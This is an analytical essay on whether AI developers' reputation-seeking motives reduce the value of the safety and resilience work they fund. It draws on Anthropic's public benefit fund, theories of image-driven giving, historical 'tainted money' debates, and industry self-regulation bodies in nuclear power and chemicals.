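# Whether reputation-seeking motives undermine the value of industry-funded AI safety work

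## What AI developers fund and why their motives are questioned

Industry-funded AI safety work is research, security work and help for the public that artificial intelligence (AI) developers pay for though no law requires it. In October 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Canelakes (2026) estimates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the stake was worth about $74 billion four days after trading began in November.

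Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that uses of the fund could include donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups and help for workers. When Anthropic made the promise, US policymakers were weighing closer oversight of AI, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* noted, and AI companies were stepping up their efforts to shape the rules. Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, said in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the announcement helped investors to "know what they're buying". A company has a reputation motive when it gives in order to be seen giving by the public, staff, investors or lawmakers. Outsiders cannot measure how much of that motive went into Anthropic's promise, but the dispute over industry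 money is mainly about whether the motive, where it exists, reduces what the money achieves.

### What societal resilience covers

Much of the work that AI developers offer to fund is labelled societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harms that widely available AI causes or enables. The idea rests on a distinction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) between changing an AI system and changing the world around it. A developer changes the system when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests or limits who may use it. These controls cover a smaller share of capable models as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another firm, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Adaptation reduces the harm without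 changing the model or restricting its spread. If criminals use a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails that still arrive, and plant false documents among its files so that a thief gets less of value.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists measures for each kind of harm. To guard against engineered disease, firms that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, detection networks can spot outbreaks early, and vaccine stockpiles can speed the response. To guard against cyberattacks, defenders can find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them, and keep offline backups in case that fails. Outside auditors can test AI systems before release, and workers who lose their jobs to AI can draw on unemployment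 insurance and retraining. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, works from a similar list. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* names engineered pandemics, critical computer systems, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people as the foundation's starting areas, and puts jobs and the economy under a separate programme.

Almost nobody has tested these measures against harms that involve AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well they work against them. This makes donors hard to judge, because a company can pay for a media-literacy campaign and take credit for it without ever learning whether it worked.

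### Why there is too little of it

Protection of this kind mostly benefits people who did not pay for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outbreak-detection network costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, $4 million of which would have fallen on an AI developer. If the developer pays for the network, society gains $90 million overall, but the developer loses $6 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point: developers have limited incentives to invest because the benefits are diffuse and they bear only some of the potential harm. Competition makes this worse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that customers or the fear of costly regulation may give a company a commercial reason to make AI safe, but argues that a race between companies can distort the calculation.

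Governments could in principle fund safety work on everyone's behalf, but Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why they are slow to do so: officials, companies and researchers need a shared understanding of the danger and the remedy; some institution needs the staff, money and technical skill to act; and for many risks countries have to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely known, and AI is moving much faster than tobacco did. Government funding is also small. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set aside up to £4 million in seed grants for projects that safeguard societal systems, though this is one of several programmes. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

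So nobody should dismiss the reputation motive at the start. If good publicity were worth $7 million to the developer in the example, the detection network would get built. But publicity depends on people noticing the network, and they notice little when it works quietly.

### What a company gives, and on what terms

A voluntary contribution is money, staff, computing power or access that a company gives without a legal obligation. Some contributions also improve the company's product. Making a model harder to misuse, for example, protects the public and gives the developer something better to sell. Anthropic has offered free Claude accounts to 10,000 scientists for up to a year, which helps research and also makes their laboratories likely customers. Claude Corps, a $150 million fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI, similarly combines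 public and commercial benefits.

The difficulty with such spending is additionality, the share of a contribution's result that would not have happened without it. If a company pays to repair ten hospitals' software, and six of them would have made the repairs that year anyway, the additionality is 40%. A developer that had to secure its model for its customers adds little by calling the work a public service, however useful the work is. There is also no agreed line between product work and public service. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as a poorly defined and inconsistently measured field, which leaves a company plenty of room to label product work as safety.

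Grants to outsiders take money out of the company. Anthropic has offered $5 million for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Much depends on whether the company can still choose recipients, direct the work, see results first, or stop the money. A company that endows an independent body and has no further involvement gives up all of these powers. Anthropic's new fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that decisions therefore stay with Anthropic and transparency is voluntary.

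Promised money also has to be distributed before it can protect anyone. Washington Jewish Week's editorial *The Promise of Billions* distinguishes between wealth that is promised, committed and distributed. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that deploying philanthropic money is hard and "not an automatic step".

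A levy is a compulsory payment that the state collects by law from the companies in an industry. It takes away a company's discretion, because all developers pay on the same terms, however generous they are, and public authorities decide where the money goes. Companies also gain little reputation by paying. However, a legislature has to pass the levy first, and until it does, voluntary funding may be the only money available.

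Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes rightly counts this as policy spending rather than charity.

### Legitimacy and safety-washing

In return for its funding, a company can hope to gain legitimacy, which is public and official acceptance that it may go on doing what it does. AI developers need a good deal of it, because some of them say openly that their technology could be catastrophic. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes statements in which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each profess to work for the benefit of humanity. Such claims need some visible support, which funding provides. This is not improper so long as the support is real.

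Safety-washing is the case where it is not: a company presents work as safety for the sake of appearance. The word follows "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. Scholl (2022), in an essay also titled *Safetywashing*, proposed it with the example of the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. Chevron spends little on the preserve, by an account that Scholl himself treats with some caution, and many millions on television advertisements about it. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, describes how an AI company might do likewise. It could choose whichever theory of safety is most convenient, or set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it no power. (The term has a narrower technical use too: *Safety Washing*, a 2026 conference paper, applies it to tests that overestimate how safe a language model is.)

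Safety-washing is harder to prove than greenwashing. One reply to *Beware safety washing* pointed out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so an outsider can rarely show that a company is doing it wrong. Safety-washing is also distinct from seeking a good reputation, since a company can strongly want praise and still describe its work honestly.

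### The two positions

On one view, the funder's motive doesn't matter. A vaccine produces the same antibodies whoever paid for it, and a software patch blocks the same attacks. In 2025, Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that helps researchers find unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. The publicity Google gained did not make that software's users less safe. Rockefeller's oil money paid for medical research and public health campaigns, and his motives don't change their results.

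People who hold this view can also argue that purity of motive is a bad test in a field so short of money. Governments are slow, competition pushes spending down, and a company's wish for praise is one of the few forces that push it up. On this view, the public loses nothing by giving that praise, while refusing money from vain companies would leave outbreaks undetected. Reputation also restrains companies, because a firm that has publicly claimed to be careful has more to lose by being careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts reputational constraints among the pressures that now lead developers to release their models safely, and that someone who stole a model would not face.

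The opposing view is that praise for developers' gifts harms the public. On this view, harm from AI depends far more on what developers may build and release than on any grant. A law applies to every developer, including those that give nothing, and it still applies when a share price falls or a founder loses interest. If a large fund persuades legislators to delay such a law for a few years, every developer operates without it in the meantime, and the loss could exceed everything the fund achieves, even if the fund spends its money well. If that is right, a gift that does real good is more dangerous than a sham because it is more likely to convince legislators that the law can wait.

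There is some evidence that companies use the language of protection in this way. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) observes that technology companies have adopted the word "resilience" both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. It also raises the possible objection that talk of resilience can make the technology seem inevitable and shift the responsibility for adjusting to it onto people downstream. Vaintrob makes the related point that a company has less reason to do the extra work of becoming safe if it already gets the approval a safe company would deserve. Even Washington Jewish Week, which thinks the AI companies deserve credit for their giving, says that voluntary giving cannot substitute for the obligations that come with disrupting people's jobs.

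The vaccine argument concerns a gift's direct effects and the argument about purchased freedom concerns its other effects, so both can be true of the same gift. An aside by Scholl links them. He thinks hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, but suspects that Chevron would care less about butterflies if environmental regulation were less expensive. In that case, the threat of regulation motivates the gift, and a gift that removes the threat also removes the reason for the next one. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on their sizes, which arguments from principle cannot establish.

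### Where a motive could change the result

A motive matters only if something happens differently because of it. Slanted grants or slanted findings would make the gift itself worth less. Weaker public demand or a later law would leave the gift intact and cost the public something elsewhere, so proof that a funded laboratory does excellent work cannot rule them out. That gives four things to test:

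- What gets funded. Funders have influence over which questions researchers study and which remedies people discuss, known as agenda shaping. Nonprofits, Wolfolds warns, "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is", and other causes can suffer neglect. The test is whether money in search of credit goes to different work from money that follows the risk, and how much protection the difference costs.
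- What researchers find. Several of the experts interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of research that companies produce, although companies also have large-scale data on how people use AI, and strong researchers. The test is whether company money changes the questions or the answers when other things are equal.
- What the public demands. People who hear that companies have a problem in hand may ask less of their governments. This would be a case of crowding out, in which one kind of action reduces the supply of another or the support for it. The test is whether support for a law falls when people learn of a voluntary effort, and whether it stays down.
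- What lawmakers do. Voluntary action can stop or postpone a law by making it seem unnecessary, an effect that goes by the name of regulatory pre-emption. (Federal pre-emption is a different matter: there a national law overrides state laws.) The test is historical. Where an industry volunteered, did the law come later or weaker than it otherwise would have, or did the volunteers sometimes help it along?

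## How a reputation motive changes what gets funded

### Whether motive matters in itself

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that someone who saves a drowning man does right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. Mill thought the motive matters to what others should think of the rescuer, but not to whether the rescue was right. Many people nonetheless feel that a good deed done for credit is worth less than the same deed done out of kindness.

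A clergyman answered with a harder case, in which a tyrant saves his enemy from drowning so that he can torture him. Mill replied, in a footnote to the second edition, that this rescue is only the first step in a different and much worse act. He thought a motive affects the morality of an act only if it changes the act. He still thought motives mattered because they can reveal a settled character that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions.

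An AI developer that pays for outbreak detection because it wants praise is like the rescuer who hopes for payment. One that pays for it to hold off a law is closer to the tyrant, because the gift is one step in a plan and people should judge the plan as a whole.

In 1905 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller gave $100,000 to the American Board of Commissioners for Foreign Missions, which ran the Congregational churches' missions abroad. That is about $2.7 million in recent money, according to The Conversation's *How a 1905 debate about tainted Rockefeller money is a reminder*. The American minister Washington Gladden objected to the gift because of where the money came from. The Board announced "A Great Gift" in its magazine, The Missionary Herald (1905), and explained that the needs of its schools and colleges had weighed on its officers for years. Within days of hearing the news, dozens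 of Congregationalist ministers denounced their own denomination for taking the money, according to Libson (2016) in *Faith in Money*.

Few people at the time doubted that Rockefeller's company, Standard Oil, had used questionable methods. Gladden campaigned for the Board to return the gift, and in Seattle that September he moved that the Board neither seek nor accept money from morally questionable sources. The occasion drew national attention, and Conley recounts in *Shall Ill-Gotten Gains Be Sought for Christian Purposes?* that many people saw Gladden as a lone voice for righteousness against the materialism of the day. The Board's members clapped and then voted to discuss "tainted money" no further, which a newspaper reported as *Applauded, but Voted Down* (1905).

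People who would have kept the money had some good replies. One was practical: a missionary society is badly placed to investigate the fortune of everyone who sends it a cheque. When opponents in Seattle questioned Gladden, he answered that the Board should determine which money was tainted, but this gave the Board no rule to go by. Another reply was that the churches would be very weak if they could not take a man's money and go on condemning him. One defender observed that Salvation Army women went into saloons to collect money.

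The saloon comparison holds for small gifts from many donors. If one bar had stopped giving, the Salvation Army would have lost little. A safety nonprofit that gets two-thirds of its income from one AI developer has much more to lose by criticising that developer.

Gladden would presumably have objected just as strongly if Rockefeller had given in secret and out of piety, so his objection is separate from concerns about reputation. The equivalent objection to AI safety funding would be that the money comes from selling the technology that creates the danger. Returning the money would not make the technology safer, so the objection matters in practice mainly when the donor gets something in return, such as the silence of people who would otherwise speak up.

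### How people judge mixed motives

People can react harshly to self-interested giving. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million over nine years for causes such as AIDS and breast cancer research. When the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year from it, the company collapsed, and by Pallotta's account one annual fundraiser's proceeds fell from $71 million to $11 million. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) cites his case and describes four experiments on why people react this way.

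In the first study, 162 adults read about a man who spent several hours a week helping at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, readers gave the man 4.75 if he helped at the shelter and 5.62 if he helped at the coffee shop. They rated the two kinds of help as about equally beneficial. A third group, who read both versions, rated the man about equally moral in each and the shelter work as clearly more beneficial (6.46 against 4.90).

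In the second experiment, 93 people imagined choosing a promoter for a fundraising drive. One promoter charged a flat $10,000, while a for-profit firm raised more money and charged 5% of what it raised. People who imagined running a charity were willing to forgo $173,470 on average to avoid the for-profit firm. People who imagined running a corporation seeking investors, with the same sums at stake, were willing to forgo $59,090.

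In the third experiment, 145 people judged a business owner who wanted more customers and spent millions on either charity or advertising. They rated him 5.70 when he gave to charity and 6.34 when he advertised. When the researchers reminded some readers that he could have spent the money the other way, the order reversed, with 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising. Newman and Cain argue that a self-interested gift makes people imagine a purer one, which the donor falls short of. In their view, advertising doesn't make people think about charity, so nobody rates the advertiser lower for failing to give.

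The last experiment used a real campaign, in which the clothing company Gap pledged half the profits from certain products to fight HIV/AIDS and malaria. Readers who learned only of the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12. Readers who also learned that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, almost the same as the 5.86 from readers who heard nothing about charity. Learning about the profit therefore removed the moral credit Gap got for donating, but didn't make the company look less moral than if it had given nothing. Readers who knew about the profit did like and trust Gap less than readers who heard nothing about charity (5.16 against 5.74), though Newman and Cain tested this drop only against the other three groups combined.

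The samples are small and come from one online pool, and the main results of the first three experiments are close to the conventional cut-off for statistical significance. The evidence that people judge tainted charity as worse than no charity is therefore weaker than the title suggests. The reversal in the third experiment is much better supported. Once people compare a self-interested gift with the real alternative, which is usually no gift, most of the hostility disappears, and their considered view is close to Mill's.

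The comparison still leaves one reason for suspicion. Newman and Cain suggest that people may prize genuine altruism because it predicts future behaviour, which Mill's footnote also implies. A donor's motive cannot change a finished vaccine, but before the donor has picked a project, it helps predict what the donor will choose, what it will want in return, and when it will stop. A donor that wants to be seen giving will prefer projects that people notice and will ask for its name on the results. It may also lose interest when news coverage fades. AI companies have already weakened or dropped some of their safety pledges.

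### Giving for the sake of image

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a model of how people behave when others are judging their motives. Each person chooses how much to contribute, a, which costs them C(a) in money or effort. They choose a to make the following sum as large as possible:

(v + m·y)·a − C(a) + x·[g·E(v) − h·E(m)]

Here v is how much the person cares about the cause, m is how much they value money, and y is the reward for each unit contributed. E(v) and E(m) are other people's estimates of v and m after seeing the contribution and the reward. g is how strongly the person wants to look caring, and h is how strongly they want to avoid looking greedy. x is visibility, meaning how many people will hear of the contribution and how long they will remember it.

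Observers see the contribution but not the reasons for it. A large gift could come from someone who cares a lot, wants the reward, or wants admiration, so observers have to guess at the mix of motives. Most of the model's results come from that guessing.

A reward can reduce giving. If volunteers get paid, onlookers wonder whether they did it for the money, so some people who would have volunteered partly to be well thought of no longer do. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. Only 30% agreed when offered about $7, but 53% did when they could give the $7 to a charity. The men's rates varied much less (28%, 37% and 33%, in the same order). An AI developer that gives away its own product faces the same doubt, because onlookers cannot tell whether it wanted to help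 or wanted customers. If it wants credit, it has a reason to prefer gifts with no obvious commercial benefit, or to keep quiet about the benefit.

Publicity also has diminishing returns. People differ in how much they want admiration, so when a good deed becomes very visible, observers attribute more of it to vanity. In the model, once visibility is high, the extra giving that reputation produces grows only with the cube root of visibility, so making a gift eight times as visible doubles that extra giving. This fits the fact that people admire anonymous donors most, although anonymous gifts make up less than 1% of donations.

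One donor's gift can encourage or discourage others, depending on whether they give to avoid looking bad or to gain honour. If most people in a group care about the cause and have no excuse for holding back, those who give nothing look bad, and each new donor increases the pressure on the rest. If few people give, donors gain honour, but each new donor reduces the honour for each. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a norm of giving among them could either take hold or fail to.

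Bénabou and Tirole regard competition for reputation as wasteful in itself, because one person's prestige comes partly at the expense of everyone else's. They warn that charities competing for donors can offer them ways to make showy sacrifices that add nothing to the supply of public goods. AI companies could compete in the same way over safety announcements, each spending more to look more careful than its rivals.

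The model describes individuals, and a company has no single level of caring for observers to estimate. But Gap's ratings dropped when readers learned about its profit, so people seem to make similar guesses about companies.

The clearest evidence on the choice of projects is in a later review by the same economists, *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010). They argue that image-seeking distorts giving heavily towards visible targets. Americans donate large sums to Harvard, Yale and Princeton and far less to primary and secondary schools. Solar panels win a household more prestige than insulation, which does more for the environment. One new theatre in Washington put donors' names on its staircases and coat room.

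An experiment with volunteer firefighters in Vermont comes closest to measuring the distortion. Carpenter and Myers measured the volunteers' altruism by how much money they shared in a game. The more altruistic volunteers spent more time on training, which few people see. They did not answer more emergency calls, which are much more public. Volunteers who had bought special licence plates advertising their rescue work answered more calls but did not train more. Much of the protective work that AI developers offer to fund resembles the training, because it happens before anything goes wrong and few people see it.

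People who seek a good image can also come to feel they have earned some slack. In experiments by Monin and Miller, people who first had a chance to show they were not prejudiced were later more likely to express a view that fitted a stereotype. The decisions were hypothetical and the subjects were individuals, so this is weak evidence about companies. Still, it suggests watching for executives who treat a safety grant as a reason to relax about their company's own products.

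### Why companies give

Economists call it corporate social responsibility when a firm sacrifices profit for the public good beyond what the law requires. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three explanations for it:

- The company takes a long view. Cutting corners on safety raises this year's profit and brings lawsuits and boycotts later, so a patient company spends more on safety.
- Customers, staff or investors want the company to do good on their behalf, and will accept higher prices, lower pay or lower returns in exchange.
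- Managers like a cause and spend the shareholders' money on it.

Strategic corporate social responsibility, a term economists take from David Baron, is a more calculating version of the long view. A company takes a responsible stance to strengthen its position. It may want to placate regulators and the public to avoid strict supervision, or it may support rules that will burden its competitors more than itself. Bénabou and Tirole think the effects of this version on society are much more ambiguous.

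Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, distinguished corporate giving motivated by profit, by altruism, and by the threat of an activist campaign. He calls the spending itself "corporate social performance" and reserves the word "responsibility" for spending that comes from moral duty. According to Bastianutti (2011), in *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics*, Baron believes that most of this spending is strategic. Nike, for example, became a leader in social performance after campaigners exposed its unethical conduct.

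Baron's distinction between moral and strategic motives is very hard to apply from outside a company. Fernández-Kranz and Santaló reasoned that spending from moral duty should not depend on how competitive an industry is. They found more social spending in more competitive industries, which suggested a strategic motive. But when Baron and two colleagues allowed for unmeasured differences between firms, the link disappeared. Profits don't settle the question either. Bénabou and Tirole report that studies find either no link or a slightly positive one between social responsibility and company returns. Taking a long-term view or meeting customers' wishes would produce a positive link, and funding managers' pet causes would produce a negative one, so a mixture of all three could produce almost any result.

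A company's choice of projects is much easier to see than its motives. Enron donated very large sums, especially around Houston, before it collapsed amid accounting fraud. The donations were real, but studying them alone would have revealed nothing about its accounts.

### A donor with a budget of 100

An invented example can show how much a donor's wish for credit might reduce the public benefit of its giving. Suppose an AI developer has 100 units of money to give and three projects to choose from. The first is a public database of AI incidents, including the developer's own failures. The second is a network that detects disease outbreaks early. The third is a media-literacy campaign with the developer's name on every poster. Each project has a social value, the benefit to the public per unit spent, and a private return, the publicity, goodwill and sales the donor gains per unit spent.

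| Project | Social value per unit | Private return per unit | Public benefit from 100 units | Donor's return from 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | 6 | 0.4 | 600 | 40 |
| Outbreak detection | 5 | 1.2 | 500 | 120 |
| Branded literacy campaign | 1 | 1.5 | 100 | 150 |

A donor that cares only about its own return funds the literacy campaign, because it would get 150 from the campaign and only 120 or 40 from the alternatives. The campaign is honest and gives the public a benefit of 100, but the same money could have done five or six times as much good.

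Now suppose independent experts publish ratings of what companies fund, and journalists, investors and prospective staff read them. Outbreak detection scores well, so the donor gets more credit for funding it, and the donor's private return on it rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Detection now brings the donor 160, compared with 150 for the campaign, so the donor switches. The public benefit rises from 100 to 500, even though the donor is as selfish as before.

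The database gets nothing in either case. The donor would not choose it unless its private return more than quadrupled, from 0.4 to above 1.6. Even if the other two projects did not exist, the donor would keep its money, because each unit spent on the database returns only 0.4 units. The donor originally passed over outbreak detection only because a showier project was available.

The two projects need different remedies because the donor neglects them for different reasons. People give too little credit for outbreak detection because they know too little about it, and better information fixes that. The database does little for the donor's reputation because every entry is a failure that a journalist, a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer can use, and better information would lead more people to read the entries. Ratings could reward candour, but the reward would have to be larger than the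 damage the entries do.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid learning whether their choices hurt others, even when nobody is watching. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which anonymous players chose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. About three-quarters took the fair option. Other players did not know whether taking the $6 would hurt or help the stranger, but could find out immediately for free. Half of them chose not to find out and took the $6. A company has stronger reasons than these players to avoid a record of its failures, because other people can read it. Researchers have measured gaps in what AI companies study about safety.

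Few donors are purely selfish. If the donor puts weight w on each unit of social value, its return per unit is 1.2 + 5w from outbreak detection and 1.5 + w from the literacy campaign. Detection gives the higher return when w is above 0.075, so a very small amount of concern for the public is enough to make the donor prefer it to the campaign. The database returns 0.4 + 6w, which is more than detection only when w is above 0.8, so the donor would have to care about the public's benefit almost as much as its own to choose the database.

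Ratings can even reduce the public benefit of such a donor's funding. Once ratings raise the private return on detection to 1.6, the donor chooses the database only if w is above 1.2. A donor with w = 1 would have funded the database before the ratings but funds detection after them, so the public benefit falls from 600 to 500. Companies that generous are presumably rare, so this loss is small compared with the gain from moving everyone else off the literacy campaign.

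Another weakness of ratings is that companies that want a good grade from safety experts would probably do just enough to get it. Blood donors did something similar in an Italian programme that awarded bronze, silver and gold medals. The medals changed behaviour only when newspapers published the results, and donors tended to stop just past the number of donations that earned each medal.

The example assumes that the hundredth unit of spending earns as much credit as the first. In practice audiences tire of a campaign, and the donor would start funding detection once more spending on the campaign earned less credit than spending on detection. Diminishing returns would never lead the donor to fund the database, though, because the database embarrasses the donor. It needs either a funder it does not embarrass or a rule that makes every developer report its incidents, so that an honest company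 does not stand out as the one with the most failures.

### The case for commercial gain

Some people who work on AI safety think commercial gain is a better foundation for it than goodwill. They argue that companies spend on safety mostly because unsafe products cost them money through lawsuits, fines, departing staff and nervous investors. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, announced new safety features after families sued it over the deaths of young users. They point to computer security as a model. As break-ins became more expensive, companies paid more for protection out of self-interest, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it.

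Funding that depends on goodwill can end suddenly. The Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in its six months of operation and ended when FTX collapsed in 2022. A business that sells safety testing earns money for as long as customers find the tests useful, and it learns quickly if they don't. Companies can also do some jobs better than charities. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a supermarket chain that sends relief convoys after a hurricane, and an AI developer that uses its models to find flaws in other people's software has a similar advantage.

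The worked example supports part of this argument. A purely unselfish donor would fund the database, which yields 6 per unit, and so could match the literacy campaign's benefit of 100 with a budget of about 17, and outbreak detection's 500 with about 83. If self-interested budgets are several times larger than unselfish ones, as seems likely for companies of this size, then a self-interested donor who funds a good project does more good than an unselfish donor could. If the self-interested donor funds the posters instead, an unselfish donor with a fairly small budget does more good.

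But the comparison with computer security is imperfect, because a bank buys protection to avoid its own losses, whereas outbreak detection mostly benefits people who pay the developer nothing. Companies seeking profit therefore supply plenty of the protection that buyers want for themselves and much less that protects other people. Critics add that commerce can change an organisation's aims. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing.

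*The Economics and Politics of Corporate Social Performance*, by Baron, Harjoto and Jo, estimates how firms' social performance, profits and exposure to social pressure affect one another. Social performance did not depend on financial performance, which suggests that companies don't cut it just because they have a bad year, but it did rise with social pressure. If AI developers behave like the firms in that study, their safety spending could survive a fall in the share price but shrink once the public stopped asking for it.

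## Industry-funded bodies that protected the public and ones that did not

Under public pressure, several industries have paid for bodies meant to protect the public, and some of these worked much better than others. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the companies that ran American reactors founded their own inspection body. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct after a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Cigarette makers paid for two national campaigns against teenage smoking, but a cigarette maker ran only one of them. Vehicle makers share the cost of an institute that studies the health effects of air pollution. All these companies had a reputation to protect, so that motive alone cannot explain why the results differed.

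### Nuclear power

Reactor companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and pay its costs. It has no legal powers, but it sends teams to inspect the companies' plants. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney describes the inspectors as experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. He dismisses the government's inspectors as inept, so his comparison needs some caution. But peer inspection has a clear advantage, because someone who has run a control room can tell whether a crew follows its procedures or only signs the forms.

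Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant that stayed out would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The operators also insured each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on compensation for nuclear accidents, if an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers, every other reactor operator in the country must help pay the rest. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks the companies understood it only after Three Mile Island.

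Rees (1994) argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that the next accident would have turned the public against nuclear power as a whole, not just the company responsible, and that well-run plants might have closed along with the bad one. Each operator was therefore hostage to the worst-run plant in the country, so a careful company had a reason to pay for inspections of other companies' reactors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 50 operators, and an accident would cost the plant's owner 1,000 and each of the other 49 companies 100. Better training at a careless plant would cost 30 a year and cut its yearly accident risk from 2% to 1%. The owner would save only 10 a year (1% of 1,000), so it won't pay for the training. The other companies would together save 49 a year (1% of 4,900), so they would gain by making the owner train its staff. If the public blamed only the owner, the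 others would save nothing and have no reason to interfere.

Shared losses gave the other companies a motive to press a careless operator, but they also needed a way to force it to act. INPO could turn to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Two referrals are very few, but INPO would rarely need to make one if operators believed that it would.

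*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the industry created its own organisations while the NRC and Congress brought in stricter inspections and safety rules. These changes happened at the same time, so nobody can now separate their effects. That makes it hard to accept Devanney's view that INPO deserves nearly all the credit and the NRC almost none.

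The evidence that INPO worked consists of a convincing account of why it should have worked and the testimony of people who watched it. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and described appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic change afterwards. His judgement deserves weight because he studied the organisation closely. But INPO inspected every American plant, so there was no uninspected group for comparison.

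### Chemicals

The chemical industry had the same problem of shared blame. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. According to industry polls, people living more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes that trade associations impose on their members and found such codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or think inherently unsafe. In the trade press, Nick Basta mentions the argument that chemical companies acted to "head off an avalanche of regulation".

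In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to follow. These companies made most of the industry's output. The programme had ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency plans, with more than 100 recommended practices. The codes listed activities for companies to carry out but let them set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

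Each company sent the association an annual assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive, and no outside check was required. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any by the time of the study. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of expulsions, because it often prevents competitors from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement.

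There were reasonable arguments that the programme could work without penalties. Executives whose companies lagged could be embarrassed in front of their peers at the thousands of meetings the association held. Managers might come to think differently about their responsibilities, and companies could teach each other cheaper ways to cut pollution. But a programme without penalties might also attract companies that wanted the good name without the work. Since all its members would look equally respectable, the public would find it harder to pick out the worst polluters, and companies that escaped attention could relax their efforts.

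King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a register of emissions that federal law requires factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A simple total of pounds emitted would have been misleading, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted how much a plant should emit from its size and type of production:

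predicted emissions = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, measured by its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated separately for each type of production in each year. A plant's score was the standardised difference between its actual and predicted emissions, so a positive score meant the plant was dirtier than similar plants. They averaged these scores for each company, giving more weight to larger plants, and measured how much the average improved each year.

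The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, as one would expect of companies with more reputation to lose. They were also dirtier than similar companies. After allowing for such differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the company scores (standard error 0.014). The gap is small, about a ninth of the usual spread in annual improvement, but unlikely to be due to chance.

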